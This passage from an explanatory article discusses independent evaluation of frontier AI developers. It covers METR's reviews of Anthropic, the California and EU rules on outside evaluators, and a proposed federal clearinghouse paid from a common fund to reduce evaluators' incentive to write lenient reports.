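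METR probably would not have published this criticism if it only wanted to please Anthropic. Still, despite its criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, both here and in its review of the August report. Both conclusions may well be right, but they don't show how METR would fare if it found a model too dangerous to release, when the developer would have much more to gain from a gentler report.

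METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast is not a good test either, because it alarmed people who worry about losing control of AI but may have pleased investors shortly before a share sale.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both regulate the most advanced models, but neither has an audit system like Gujarat's. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, as CIO Dive reports. Large developers must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the act does not require them to hire any. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual independent audits from 2026.

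The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further by committing developers of models with systemic risk to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. Developers are exempt if a model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing the code is voluntary, and the developer appoints the evaluator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both the California act and the EU's rules.

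The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could in principle use this power to repeat an evaluator's tests, but the power is not a routine check on every report. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop that the Commission's AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, so regulators and developers draw on some of the same experts.

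Requiring companies to hire an auditor achieves little if the audit covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The Center warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

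### Paying from a common fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a system closer to the Gujarat model. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors, assigns them to audits and collects fees from AI companies. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. The Federation prefers this to testing by a government agency because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

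A common fund reduces what an evaluator loses by offending one company. Suppose five developers each spend $10 million a year on evaluation, hiring two of ten evaluators for $5 million apiece. If an evaluator publishes a harsh report and its client leaves, it loses all $5 million. If the developers instead pay into a fund that supports all ten evaluators equally, and the offended developer stops paying, the fund drops from $50 million to $40 million. Each evaluator, including the critic, then loses $1 million.

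The gain from a lenient report therefore falls by 80% in this example, which makes honesty easier to sustain even if outsiders seldom discover false reports. But the Federation wants the fee to be opt-in, so a developer offended by one evaluator's report could leave and save its whole $10 million. The nine evaluators that had said nothing would lose money too, and they might press the tenth to be milder next time. A compulsory fee would prevent this but would need more political support.

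No 2026 agreement took the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as neutral assignment would. The Federation's four main recommendations don't include routinely repeating completed audits, although the government could add this as part of its oversight. Duflo and colleagues thought the parts of the Gujarat reform depended on one another, so a clearinghouse that assigned auditors but never checked their work might disappoint.

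A common fund would also do little to secure evaluators' access. METR and Transluce already refuse developers' fees, and new money would mainly reduce their need for donors. They would still need to see unreleased models and internal records to do their work, and under a voluntary scheme a developer could withdraw that access along with its fee.
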